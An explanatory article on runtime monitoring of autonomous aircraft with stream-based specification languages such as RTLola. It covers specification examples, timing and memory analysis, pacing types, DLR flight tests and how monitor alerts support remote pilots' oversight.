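# Runtime monitoring of autonomous aircraft with stream-based specification languages, and what it offers human oversight

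## Why autonomous aircraft are monitored in flight

Runtime monitoring checks a computer-controlled system while it runs. A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that reads the system's data, compares them with a specification and reports the result. The specification is the formal text that defines what the monitor computes and what counts as a violation. On an uncrewed aircraft, the data include position, speed, altitude and battery charge. A violation may be as minor as a sensor that stops sending data or as serious as a flight outside the permitted area. Engineers can program these checks by hand, or they can use a stream-based specification language to write them as equations over streams, which are sequences of values over time. A tool then turns the equations into a monitor.

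Academics call the field runtime verification. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that researchers disagree on whether "monitoring" and "verification" mean the same thing. Schirmer (2025) uses the two names interchangeably in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*.

The same few institutions recur in the work on aircraft. The stream-based language RTLola comes from Bernd Finkbeiner's group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and Saarland University. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) contributes aircraft and flight tests. Schirmer works at DLR and wrote his doctoral thesis under Finkbeiner, so the people who report how RTLola performed in flight often built the monitors themselves. NASA develops Copilot, a stream-based language whose specifications compile into C code that runs in constant time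 and memory. NASA also studies how people fly aircraft from the ground.

### What reaches the pilot on the ground

The remote pilot, who is responsible for one aircraft from the ground, works almost entirely from visual displays. Hobbs notes in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that this pilot cannot hear hail on the fuselage, smell an onboard fire or feel turbulence. In focus groups that Hobbs held with two colleagues, one pilot described flying an aircraft that had a stuck throttle and climbed past its commanded altitude. The pilot had digital gauges and a delayed data link, and did not notice the climb until the aircraft was 300 feet too high.

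The data contained all the information needed to detect that fault. In one example property from Schirmer's thesis, the altimeter must show a climb within one second of a command to climb. A similar check on the command to level off could have produced an alert well before the pilot worked out the fault from the gauges.

Distance also delays communication. By Hobbs's figures, a command from a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, and the reply takes about as long. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Nobody can steady an aircraft by hand with these delays, so virtually every remotely piloted aircraft carries some automation, and the pilot's job is to manage it. The link can also fail for milliseconds or for hours, and the aircraft then follows a procedure that the pilot stored in advance. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023), in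 *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, describe the same problem for the air taxis and delivery drones that NASA expects, because the people on the ground will have only sensor data and camera feeds, which are both prone to delays and dropouts.

Autonomous aircraft also encounter situations that nobody planned for. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the first cut power to its six propellers 217 feet above the ground, and the second did the same at 183 feet four minutes later. Lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had produced readings typical of a landed aircraft, so the software shut down the propellers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave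 the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication that came from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

The details are disputed. Early reports, based on NTSB documents, said rain had interfered with the updated sensors, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg's sources thought the previous model's backup sensors would probably have prevented the shutdown. Amazon called that reasoning irresponsible in a statement reprinted in Futurism's *Droning On*. The following October, two more MK30s flew into a construction crane's boom in Arizona, one shortly after the other.

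### Testing, proof and the flight in progress

Engineers have two established ways of looking for such faults before take-off. One is testing, in which they run the system in a chosen set of situations and compare what it does with what it should do. Testing is cheap and uses the real machine, but its results hold only for the runs that took place, and no team can try every combination of wind, traffic, sensor fault and software state.

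Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. The engineer builds a mathematical model M of the system and states a property φ in a formal language, for example that the motors never stop in the air. The proof then has to cover every possible run σ of the model:

∀σ ∈ runs(M): σ ⊨ φ

where σ ⊨ φ means that the run σ satisfies φ. No amount of testing gives a guarantee of that strength. But it is a guarantee about M, and the aircraft may differ from M. The proof also rests on assumptions about the environment, and it gets expensive quickly. Model checking, the automatic form of formal verification, generally has to generate all the states that the model can reach, and their number is often huge. Aircraft make this worse, as Schirmer notes, because their motion and the air around them change continuously. Machine-learning components typically come with few formal guarantees, if any.

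Runtime verification checks whether σ ⊨ φ only for the trace σ that the aircraft is currently producing, rather than for all traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of data from one flight or test. Checking a single trace is much easier. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, a simple kind of abstract machine. Deciding whether one automaton accepts everything that another accepts is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Deciding whether an automaton accepts one given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, a far lower complexity class. A monitor also needs no model of the system, so it can check a component whose inner workings nobody has described, such as a purchased library or a neural network.

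A monitor checks only the flights that actually happen, so *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) rates its overall guarantees as weaker than those of model checking. Detecting a violation also does not prevent it. Leucker and Schallhart describe a monitor that stays in the finished product as "testing forever", which is fair, though some of these tests will fail during flight.

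The three methods work best together, as the Pendleton crashes illustrate. Testing found the fault, but two aircraft crashed in the process. A proof that the software cuts the power only after landing might well have succeeded if the model had assumed that the lidar detects landing correctly. That is an assumption about the environment, and Leucker and Schallhart argue that such assumptions should be checked at runtime.

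A monitor's verdict states whether the flight satisfies the specification, but it is often inconclusive because the flight is not over. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three values: true, false and inconclusive. For example, the rule that the aircraft never leaves its permitted area is inconclusive until the first breach makes it false. It cannot become true in mid-flight, since the next position could still be outside. The rule that the aircraft will eventually land becomes true on landing and cannot become false, however long the flight lasts. If the rule instead requires the aircraft to land within ten seconds, the monitor can reach a verdict of either true or false. When a monitor is silent, the person on the ground can conclude only that it has so far found no violation of the properties someone thought to specify, not that the flight is safe.

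Those properties can also be wrong. Schirmer's thesis includes a tool, SpecVerifier, that proves whether a specification does what its writer intended. When he applied it to existing avionics specifications, he found previously unknown critical bugs.

### From sensor to verdict

In an example from *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020), a monitor checks that the altitude from a sonic altimeter, which uses sound, differs by no more than a set amount from the altitude implied by air pressure.

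The barometer measures the pressure and sends the value to the flight computer. Instrumentation, the wiring or code that gives the monitor access to the data, passes on a copy. Ideally the value already travels over a shared data bus and the monitor reads it there. Otherwise engineers have to add code that sends it, and the extra messages may cause a flight computer that is already close to its limit to miss deadlines. The monitor, which may run on the same computer or on separate hardware, then converts the pressure into altitude using the pressure and temperature at sea level. It subtracts the sonic altimeter's value and compares the difference with the threshold. A single outlier may mean nothing, so the specification can require several excessive differences in a row; Schwenger requires three in a similar check on two speed sensors. If the condition holds, a trigger fires and sends a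 message.

Schwenger's rule is that sending data to the monitor must not disturb the aircraft, and that the monitor may interfere with the flight only by raising an alarm.

Altitude is one subject among many. Schirmer sorts the properties worth monitoring into five levels and gives examples for each:

| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | a single sensor or other element | the lidar delivers at least one valid measurement every second |
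| System | several related elements | acceleration, added up over one second, matches the change in speed |
| Aircraft | the outputs of several systems | a command to climb leads to a climb within one second |
| Mission | whether the task is still feasible | the aircraft passes waypoint A, then B, and reaches G |
| Operation | the limits on the whole operation | the aircraft triggers a safe landing within 30 seconds after an emergency helicopter enters the airspace |

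So far, this section has described online monitoring, which takes place during the flight. An online monitor has to process values in the order they arrive, keep pace with them and use no more memory than is available on board. Offline monitoring checks a finished recording after the flight, so the algorithm can read it several times, or backwards, and take as long as it needs. RTLola supports both, as Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*.

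An offline verdict comes too late to help the flight it concerns, but it can improve the next one. Developers test a specification on recordings before they use it in flight. They mark the moments when they expect an alarm, run the monitor over the recording, and compare its alarms with the ones they expected. According to Schwenger, a difference usually means either that the specification contains a mistake or that two people understood the same requirement differently. The online monitor's output also helps investigators after a mission, because ordinary logs may omit data for lack of resources.

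### Two uses of a verdict

When an online monitor reports a violation, Baumeister and colleagues allow either the system itself or the person operating it to start countermeasures. In their running example, the monitor notifies a drone when another aircraft comes close and keeps approaching for five seconds, so that the drone can take evasive action. The same message could appear on a remote pilot's screen instead. The specification would hardly change, but everything that happens after the trigger would have to meet different demands.

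An automatic response may open a parachute, or hand control from a complex function to a simpler, trusted one, a design known as run-time assurance. It works in fractions of a second and needs no radio link, but it has to be right without anyone's judgement. An alert lets a person use judgement, but it has to reach them, get their attention and make sense while they can still act. Of the two, only the alert bears directly on human oversight, which is a prepared person's ability to follow a running system and intervene to reduce its risks. An automatic response may reduce the same risks without the person learning of it until afterwards.

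If the drones at Pendleton had carried a monitor that compared the lidar with an independent source of altitude, an alert when the first drone's propellers stopped would have come too late for a remote pilot to act. An object in free fall from 217 feet hits the ground in a little under four seconds. An automatic response that blocked the shutdown for as long as the two altitudes disagreed might have saved the aircraft. The second drone crashed four minutes after the first, so a person who had learned from the monitor why the first one fell could perhaps have intervened.

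The time available to react depends on the property being monitored. Schwenger expects checks on raw sensor values to need a near-immediate reaction and mission-level checks to tolerate slight delays. This suggests leaving the former to machines and the latter to people, although even high-level checks can leave people little time. Schirmer's emergency helicopter example, which belongs to the highest of his five levels, leaves 30 seconds to trigger a safe landing. That may be enough for a remote pilot who is already watching the right display and has a working link, but a pilot who first has to find out where the aircraft is and what it is doing could easily use up most of it.

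## How a stream-based specification is written and evaluated

In their tutorial, Baumeister and colleagues develop the specification for the drone that watches for approaching aircraft. They start with a stationary obstacle, such as a tree, and end with any number of moving aircraft. The code below follows theirs, with shorter names and an invented position for the tree.

### Equations over positions

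```
import math
input lat: Float
input lon: Float
constant tree_lat: Float := 49.30
constant tree_lon: Float := 7.05

output dist := sqrt((lat - tree_lat)**2.0 + (lon - tree_lon)**2.0)
output approaching := dist.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: dist) >= dist

trigger approaching && dist < 0.1 "Obstacle ahead"
```

The two input streams carry the drone's latitude and longitude. The monitor evaluates each output stream's equation for every new position, so `dist` is a sequence of distances. The stream `approaching` compares each distance with the previous one, which `offset(by: -1)` retrieves. The first distance has no predecessor, so RTLola requires a default, which here is the current distance. The trigger sends its message whenever both of its conditions hold.

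Formally, a specification is a relation between input and output streams. If the expression eᵢ defines an output stream, then σᵢ is a correct sequence of values for that stream when

σᵢ(j) = val(eᵢ)(j) for every position j

where val computes an expression from the values that the streams have at position j. Access to the past needs two cases:

val(e.offset(by: −n).defaults(to: d))(j) = val(e)(j − n) if j ≥ n, and val(d)(j) otherwise.

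Five invented distances show the equations at work:

| Position | `dist` | Previous value | `approaching` | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | none, so the default 0.14 | true | silent |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.14 | true | silent |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | true | fires |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | true | fires |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.09 | false | silent |

At position 0 the monitor compares 0.14 with itself, and because the comparison is ≥ rather than >, the drone counts as approaching before it has moved. At position 3 the trigger fires again, although the distance has not changed. The engineer may well want this, since an aircraft that stays close can still be dangerous, but replacing ≥ with > would change the result. The distance equation is also a simplification, because it treats latitude and longitude as flat coordinates and leaves out altitude. If the coordinates are in degrees, the threshold of 0.1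 is about 11 kilometres from north to south and less from east to west.

### Data that arrive at different times

Monitoring the distance to another aircraft requires two more inputs, `other_lat` and `other_lon`. Substituting them for the tree's coordinates produces a valid specification, but it may never raise an alert. By default, RTLola evaluates an output only when all the inputs it depends on receive a new value at the same moment. The drone's satellite receiver and the other aircraft's position reports have no common clock, so their values may never coincide. In that case, the monitor never computes a distance and raises no alert as the aircraft approaches. A remote pilot could not distinguish this from having no aircraft nearby.

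The repaired version states when the monitor should compute a distance, and allows it to use values that are not brand new:

```
output dist @((lat && lon) || (other_lat && other_lon)) :=
    sqrt((lat.hold(or: 0.0) - other_lat.hold(or: 0.0))**2.0
       + (lon.hold(or: 0.0) - other_lon.hold(or: 0.0))**2.0)
```

The condition after the @ sign makes the monitor compute a new distance whenever either aircraft reports its position. `hold` retrieves the latest value of a stream, however old it is, and needs a default for the time before the first value. The default here, 0.0, places an aircraft that has not yet reported at zero latitude and longitude, in the Gulf of Guinea. This is harmless as long as the drones fly elsewhere.

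Another weakness of evaluation that depends on new data is that it stops when the data stop, so the monitor cannot detect a frozen system. RTLola therefore also has periodic streams, which the monitor evaluates at a fixed frequency whether or not data arrive. Schwenger (2022), in *Statically-Analyzed Stream Monitoring for Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses one to check a sensor that should deliver ten readings a second. Once a second, the monitor counts the readings from the past minute and marks the sensor as faulty if there are fewer than 590 or more than 610.

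That count is a sliding window, a computation over the most recent stretch of time. In the drone specification, a five-second window makes the trigger less sensitive to fluctuations in the satellite position:

```
trigger @1Hz dist.hold(or: 1.0) < 0.1 &&
    approaching.aggregate(over_exactly: 5s, using: forall).defaults(to: false)
    "Aircraft approaching"
```

The function `forall` returns true only if every value of `approaching` in the last five seconds was true. With `over_exactly`, the window has no result until five full seconds have passed, and the default `false` keeps the trigger from firing until then.

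### The cost of smoothing

Sliding windows make a monitor less nervous, but they also make it slower. A specification for altitude shows by how much:

```
input altitude: Float
output avg_altitude @1Hz :=
    altitude.aggregate(over_exactly: 60s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
trigger avg_altitude > 300.0 "Average altitude above 300 m"
```

Suppose that a drone has been flying level at 200 m for more than a minute and then starts to climb at 5 m/s. After t seconds its altitude is 200 + 5t, so it passes 300 m after 20 seconds. For the first minute of the climb, the window contains 60 − t seconds of level flight at 200 m and t seconds of climbing, during which the mean altitude was 200 + 2.5t. The average over the whole window is therefore

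A(t) = [(60 − t) · 200 + t · (200 + 2.5t)] / 60 = 200 + t²/24

When the drone passes 300 m, the average is only 216.7 m. This average exceeds 300 m once t² is greater than 2,400, just before 49 seconds. The monitor computes 296.0 m at 48 seconds and 300.04 m at 49 seconds, when the trigger fires. By then the drone is at 445 m, 29 seconds after crossing the limit. The emergency helicopter rule allows 30 seconds to trigger a safe landing, so a window like this one could use up nearly all of that time before the remote pilot was alerted.

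The delay never exceeds about half the length of the window, but how far the drone overshoots depends on its speed:

| Climb rate | Drone passes 300 m | Trigger fires | Altitude at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | after 100 s | after about 130 s | about 330 m |
| 5 m/s | after 20 s | after 49 s | 445 m |
| 10 m/s | after 10 s | after 35 s | 550 m |

The alert is therefore least useful in the fastest climbs, when it matters most. A short excursion above 300 m may not trigger it. If the drone climbs from 200 m to 350 m at 5 m/s and immediately descends at the same rate, it spends 20 seconds above 300 m, but the average peaks at 275 m.

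In return, the monitor tolerates bad readings. If the altimeter delivers one value a second and the drone is flying level at 200 m, a single false reading would have to exceed 6,200 m to lift the average above 300 m. A trigger on the raw altitude would fire at the first false reading above the limit. As a compromise, the engineer can write a trigger that fires only when every reading in the last three seconds is above 300 m, using the same `forall` function as in the drone example. In the climb at 5 m/s, that trigger fires after 23 seconds, at 315 m. A single falsely high reading cannot set it off, but a falsely low one would delay it by up to three seconds.

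A check with a long window can still react quickly if its threshold lies close to the normal value. Schwenger's sensor check also covers a minute, but if the sensor fails completely, the count drops by ten every second and falls below the threshold of 590 within about two seconds. The altitude trigger is slow because the average has to rise by 100 m while still including earlier flight from the past minute. An average suits a limit on sustained behaviour, but it is the wrong choice for a ceiling that the drone must not cross.

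### One stream for each aircraft

The specification so far handles one other aircraft, and nobody can say in advance how many a drone will meet. RTLola's answer is the parameterized stream, one definition with many instances. Every position report now carries the identifier of the aircraft that sent it, `other_id`, and the monitor keeps a separate stream of positions for each identifier:

```
output position(id)
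    spawn with other_id
    eval when id = other_id with (other_lat, other_lon)
    close @true when silent(id).hold(or: false)

output silent(id)
    spawn with other_id
    eval @10s with position(id).aggregate(over: 10s, using: count) = 0
    close @true when silent(id).hold(or: false)
```

The spawn clause determines when the monitor creates an instance and with which parameter value. The eval clause determines when the instance gets a new value and how the monitor computes it. The close clause determines when the monitor deletes the instance. When aircraft 17 first reports its position, the monitor creates `position(17)` and `silent(17)`, and the streams for distance and approach get their own instances in the same way. Later reports from aircraft 17 update only the instances with that number. The trigger also has a parameter, so its message can name the aircraft. Its spawn clause also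 requires the aircraft to be within the threshold, so the monitor doesn't compute the five-second window for aircraft that are far away.

The stream `silent` checks every ten seconds whether any report arrived in the previous ten, so an aircraft that stops reporting stays in the monitor's memory for 10 to 20 seconds. As the drone moves, the monitor keeps computing its distance from the aircraft's last known position. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s covers up to 1.2 kilometres in that time. Anyone who acts on an alert needs to know the age of the position used to compute it, and a specification can easily compute that age as another output stream.

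Spawn and close clauses can also start a timer for a single event, such as a command the aircraft must carry out before a deadline.

### Order and memory

Monitors must be free of runtime errors and stay within a fixed amount of memory however long they run, as Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola*. RTLola's tools therefore analyse each specification before interpreting it or compiling it into software or a circuit.

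The first step is to draw a dependency graph, which has a node for every stream. If the equation of stream s reads stream t, the graph has an edge from s to t. The weight of the edge is the offset, which is 0 for the current value and −1 for the previous one. In the tree example, `dist` has edges of weight 0 to `lat` and `lon`. `approaching` has two edges to `dist`, with weights 0 and −1, because it reads both the current and the previous distance. The trigger has edges of weight 0 to `dist` and `approaching`. The monitor has to compute the target of a weight-0 edge before the source, so it evaluates the inputs first, then `dist`, `approaching` and the trigger, regardless of the order in which the engineer wrote the equations.

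Some specifications have no such order. No values satisfy the equations s := t + 1 and t := s. The equations s := t and t := s hold for any value, as long as both streams have the same one. In both cases the graph contains a cycle of weight 0, so RTLola rejects the specification. A running total depends on its own previous value, so its cycle has weight −1 and the monitor can compute it. Clauses for spawning and closing complicate the rule without changing its purpose. Schwenger proves that every specification passing his version of the check has exactly one correct output for any input.

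The same graph shows how much the monitor has to store. If no equation reads further back than n values of a stream, the monitor can discard everything older. In the tree example, it needs to keep only the previous distance.

Windows make the calculation harder because they cover a length of time rather than a number of values. An altimeter that delivers 100 values a second fills a 60-second window with 6,000 values, and a faster one fills it with more. If the monitor could evaluate the window at any moment, merging values as they arrive would be unsafe. The window might later have to include only one of two readings that arrived a fraction of a second apart, and the monitor could not separate them after adding them together.

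This is why RTLola allows such windows only in periodic streams. If the evaluation schedule is fixed in advance at once a second, all readings within the same second enter and leave the window together. The monitor can then divide the timeline into one-second sections and keep a partial result for each. For an average, the partial result is a sum and a count. The altitude example needs 60 of these pairs, or 960 bytes at 8 bytes per number, regardless of how often the altimeter produces a reading. Every second the monitor adds the newest pair, drops the oldest, and divides the total sum by the total count. The method works for functions that can be computed from partial results, such as sums, averages, minima and variances. It does not work for medians, because the medians of 60 separate seconds do not determine the median of the minute.

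Schwenger combines these costs into one formula. In simplified notation, a monitor that evaluates its streams one after another needs at most

M = C + Σₛ Nₛ · (μₛ · bₛ + Wₛ)

where C is the working space for the most demanding expression, Nₛ the number of instances of stream s, μₛ the number of values the monitor stores for each instance, bₛ the size of one value, and Wₛ the memory for partial window results. An engineer can compare M with the memory on board before the aircraft leaves the ground.

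The weak point of the formula is Nₛ, which is 1 for an ordinary stream. For a parameterized stream, Schwenger uses the number of values the parameter can take, such as 256 for 8-bit object numbers. The tutorial's 64-bit aircraft identifiers allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ instances, so the formula gives a bound larger than any computer's memory. Baumeister and colleagues accept that a monitor for an unlimited number of aircraft needs unlimited memory, and rely on the close clause to keep actual use predictable. With `silent`, memory grows with the number of identifiers the drone has received in the last 10 to 20 seconds. That number is small in normal traffic, but a faulty receiver that garbled the identifiers would create a new set of instances with every message. If the bound has to be firm, the engineer must limit the number of aircraft and decide which ones the monitor should ignore when the limit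 is reached.

### Ruling out missing values

A monitor can also fail because it tries to read a value that does not exist at that moment. Consider two inputs a and b, and two outputs:

```
output x @b := b
output y @a := x
```

If `a` receives a value and `b` does not, the monitor has to compute `y` but has no current value of `x`. *Pacing Types* (Kohn, Correnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a type system that finds such errors before the flight. An ordinary type describes what a value is, such as a number or text, while a pacing type describes when a stream has a value, as a formula over the inputs. In this example, `x` has the pacing type `b` and `y` has the pacing type `a`.

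The central rule concerns direct access, in which one stream reads the current value of another. Let τ_must be the pacing of the stream that reads, and τ_can the pacing of the stream it reads from. The access is allowed only if

τ_must ⊨ τ_can

which means that every moment described by τ_must is also a moment described by τ_can. In the example, τ_must is a and τ_can is b. A new value of a does not imply a new value of b, so the type system rejects the specification. If the pacing of `y` were `@(a && b)`, the specification would pass. It would also pass if `y` used `hold`, but then `y` might go on repeating an old value long after `x` had stopped.

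Kohn and colleagues prove that a specification that passes has, for every possible combination of inputs, output streams that satisfy all its equations. The proof covers a core language without fixed frequencies, sliding windows or parameters, so it does not extend to the complete drone specification.

A specification can also pass the type check and still be useless. One example is a warning about a battery that overheats while charging. If the monitor evaluates the warning only when a battery level and a temperature arrive together, the types are correct, but the two sensors may never report at the same time. The first moving-aircraft specification has the same flaw. Pacing types guarantee that the monitor can compute a value whenever the specification requires one, but the engineer must ensure that it requires one often enough.

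Parameterized streams introduce new kinds of error because their instances are created and removed as the data changes. In *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn (2026) give an example of a faulty specification that most readers would probably accept as correct. One stream computes the average distance to each aircraft once a second, starting when the aircraft first appears. A trigger, also evaluated once a second, starts when the aircraft comes within a certain distance, and compares the current average with the previous one. Suppose the aircraft appears at 12.0 seconds and crosses the threshold at 15.4. The monitor computes the averages at 13.0, 14.0, 15.0 and so on, but evaluates the trigger at 16.4, 17.4, 18.4 and so on, so there is never a current average for the trigger to read.

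Their type system rejects this specification. It adds the conditions in the spawn, eval and close clauses to the pacing type, and allows direct access to a stream instance only if that instance is certain to exist and have a value at that moment. It also checks that both streams refer to the same aircraft, by requiring that their parameters come from the same expression. The main theorem is that no direct access can fail in a specification that the type system accepts.

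To provide these guarantees, the type checker has to decide whether one condition implies another. In general, this requires solving arbitrary arithmetic problems, and Baumeister and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so in every case. Their implementation instead compares the text of the conditions. It cannot establish that i > 7 implies i > 5, for example, so it rejects some specifications that would have worked, and the engineer has to rewrite them. It does not, however, accept specifications that violate the guarantees. On a 2020 laptop, the check took only 0.6 seconds for an 86-line geofence specification and at most 18 seconds for artificial worst cases with up to 100 streams.

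These results all concern the specification. NASA's Copilot developers have also worked on the separate question of whether the generated program computes what the specification defines.

### From Lustre to RTLola

Equations over streams are older than runtime monitoring. Engineers have long programmed industrial control systems in synchronous languages such as Lustre and Esterel. A synchronous program runs in steps, reading its inputs and computing its outputs at each step. Lola, which a group including Finkbeiner published in 2005, uses the same scheme for monitors. Every event contains a value for every input, and the monitor produces a verdict for every event.

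RTLola's developers disagree about how closely stream-based specification languages are related to synchronous languages. Schwenger describes Lola as a variant of the synchronous languages for monitoring, while Kohn and colleagues write that the two families developed independently and faced similar problems. Schwenger's account fits the original Lola better, since the title of its paper refers to monitoring synchronous systems, but the independence is easier to see in Lola's successors.

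About a decade later, Lola 2.0 added streams that the monitor creates while it runs, for use in computer networks, where connections constantly open and close. Three real-time languages, RTLola, Striver and TeSSLa, followed soon after. They dropped the assumption that all inputs arrive together, which does not hold for an aircraft with many separate sensors. They differ in how strictly they limit the monitor's activity. According to Schwenger, a TeSSLa specification can require infinitely many computations within a finite time, but Striver and RTLola rule this out.

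### The same rule in temporal logic

Many other monitors use temporal logic, in which a property is a single formula about how a system behaves over time. Signal Temporal Logic applies this idea to continuous quantities such as altitude. One of Schwenger's examples works in both styles: after a landing command, the drone has to be on the ground within 100 seconds. With "below 1 m" for "on the ground", the formula is

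G (command → F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ (altitude < 1))

where G means "at all times", and F with the interval from 0 to 100 means "at some point in the next 100 seconds". In RTLola, the rule takes more space:

```
input command: Bool
input altitude: Float

output timer
    spawn when command
    eval @100s with true
    close when timer

trigger
    spawn when command
    eval @100s when altitude.aggregate(over: 100s, using: min).defaults(to: 999.0) >= 1.0
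         with "Not on the ground after 100 s"
    close when timer
```

The formula specifies what must hold after the command, whereas the stream version waits 100 seconds, checks the lowest altitude over that time, and then deletes the timer and the trigger. The formula is shorter and, for a rule of this size, clearer. Schwenger grants that logics suit short properties and are easier to analyse automatically, but finds long, nested formulas hard to read.

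The two versions also differ in meaning. Suppose a drone receives a command, lands after 40 seconds, takes off again, and ignores a second command received at 50 seconds. The drone violates the formula at 150 seconds, but the RTLola monitor raises no alarm because it does not create a timer for the second command while the first timer is still running. The engineer could catch the violation by giving each command its own instance, but the number of instances would then depend on the number of commands.

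Schwenger makes a related objection to real-time logics. He argues that, to check a rule that y must follow x within three seconds, a monitor has to store the time of every x, and there is no limit on how many x can occur in three seconds. This overstates the problem for an alarm on this rule, because the next y satisfies the rule for every x still waiting, so the monitor needs to store only the time of the oldest one. The objection does apply if y must follow between two and three seconds after x, because a y may then satisfy the rule for some of the waiting x and come too early for others.

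The form of the result matters more to the person on the ground than the monitor's memory use. A temporal logic formula produces a verdict, and some versions of the logic also measure how clearly the system met or missed the requirement. For example, if the drone never came below 12 m, it missed the 1 m threshold by 11 m. In either notation, an alarm about the landing rule has to wait the full 100 seconds, since the drone might still land at the last moment. But a stream specification can also report figures during the wait. Another output stream could divide the drone's altitude by the time left to give the descent rate needed to meet the deadline. If the drone is still at 200 m sixty seconds after the command, it has to descend at 5 m/s, and a remote pilot who sees that figure has 40 seconds left to act.

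## DLR's research helicopter and a 29-gram drone: where the monitor runs

A monitor needs processor time, memory and power, and an aircraft has little to spare. Engineers can run the monitor on the flight computer or on separate hardware. Using the flight computer adds no weight, but a slow monitor can then delay the flight software. DLR and Finkbeiner's group started with the flight computer. Their test aircraft came from ARTIS, DLR's fleet of uncrewed helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft for research on autonomous flight. The collaboration began in 2015, according to *RTLola* (Finkbeiner 2021).

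### Writing down what the engineers know

The monitor was first used to analyze recorded flight data. ARTIS aircraft log data from all their sensors and software modules, and checking these logs by hand was slow and prone to error. Torens, Adolf and colleagues, in *Towards Intelligent System Health Management using Runtime Monitoring*, note that an expert often has to judge by "gut feeling" whether a logged value is normal, because nobody has written down the limit. Given logs from enough past flights, a monitor can find the highest and lowest values and so suggest a limit. It can also copy the relevant moments into a smaller log, for example every moment when the aircraft exceeded a certain speed.

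Torens and colleagues also warn that the safety pilot, who sits at a ground station and can take over from the autopilot, may notice abnormal behaviour only when it is too late to recover. They suggest that the display highlight a value in a signal colour once it passes its limit, and hide some less important values until they pass their limits. They did not try either idea with pilots.

Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, describe about a year of this work, which they first presented in 2017. They interviewed the engineers responsible for each component, wrote the specifications together with them in Lola, RTLola's predecessor, and tried the results on recordings of known test runs. One specification checks the position that the navigation software computes. If d is the distance between two successive positions, v the measured speed and Δt the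 time between the readings, the monitor reports an invalid GPS signal when

d − v · Δt > 1 m

At 20 m/s and 50 readings a second, the aircraft moves 0.4 m between readings, so one specification counts a step of more than 1.4 m as a jump. Another detects stretches of at least three seconds at nearly constant speed, which engineers can compare with the commands the aircraft was following. A third tracks the mission software's state, detects transitions that should not occur, and checks that a landing takes no more than 20 seconds.

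Some of the specifications printed in these papers would not work as intended. Torens and colleagues want the autopilot to be off within 120 milliseconds of the safety pilot taking over. This check matters for human oversight because it tests whether an intervention has an effect. But the printed trigger is inverted and fires whenever the autopilot behaves correctly. Adolf and colleagues' three fuel warnings are based on the fraction of fuel used instead of the fraction left, so all of them, including "Urgent: Refill Fuel!", would fire at the first reading with a full tank. Each fires only once, so the pilot would get no warning when the tank was nearly empty. Their landing check keeps its timer at zero while the aircraft is landing, so the timer can never reach 20 seconds.

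These may be slips from preparing the papers for print. Replaying an ordinary flight would expose the first two immediately, because the monitor would raise false alarms. The error in the landing check is more worrying because the check would raise no alarms on normal recordings, just like a correct one. Only a recording of a landing that took too long could reveal the mistake.

On an ordinary dual-core computer, the monitor checked logs of up to 15 minutes within seconds and used less than 1.5 MB of memory. Adolf and colleagues ran it over sets of logs to find thresholds and the limits of normal behaviour. They say these checks were highly beneficial for debugging but do not name a fault they found this way, so their evidence for the monitor's speed is stronger than their evidence that it finds faults.

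For this work, the team also added floating-point arithmetic and trigonometric functions to Lola, because the position check needs them. Other additions were a switch statement for describing state machines, triggers that fire only once or only when a condition changes, and commands for filtering and tagging logs. Most of the specifications never had to wait indefinitely for future values, so the team tuned the monitor for specifications that run in constant memory.

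### Sharing the flight computer

For the online tests, the team connected the ARTIS flight computer, which had a 1.8 GHz Pentium processor and 1 GB of memory, to a simulated world. The hardware did not separate the monitor from the flight software. ARTIS had no data bus for a monitor to read, so the team attached the monitor to the existing logging interface.

They then measured how often the navigation, flight control and mission software ran. All three averaged 50.0 Hz, both without a monitor and with one, two or three monitors. To simulate a burst of work, the team made the monitors collect 100 sets of values and evaluate them all at once. The averages became 50.1, 50.3 and 50.2 Hz. Adolf and colleagues conclude that the monitor was fast enough for this setting and that the bursts slightly affected the timing.

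It may seem odd that extra work should make the software run faster. The likely explanation lies in how the monitor computes the average. It converts each interval into a frequency, 1/Δt, and averages the frequencies. If the intervals alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 milliseconds, the software still runs 50 times a second, but the monitor reports

(1/0.0185 + 1/0.0215) / 2 ≈ 50.3 Hz

The higher figure would then be a sign of uneven timing. An average also barely changes when a single step is late, though one late step can be dangerous in flight control. In a ten-minute mission at 50 Hz, which has 30,000 steps, delaying one step by a tenth of a second would change the average by less than 0.01 Hz. The specifications also computed the lowest and highest frequency, which would have shown such a delay, but the published table gives only averages.

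### A separate chip for the monitor

In 2020 the group moved the monitor off the flight computer (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*). They used superARTIS, a helicopter with two rotors. It weighs up to 85 kg at take-off and carries up to 30 kg of payload, according to DLR's *superARTIS* fact sheet. (The 2020 paper mistakenly gives 85 kg as the payload.) An aircraft of this size can easily carry another circuit board.

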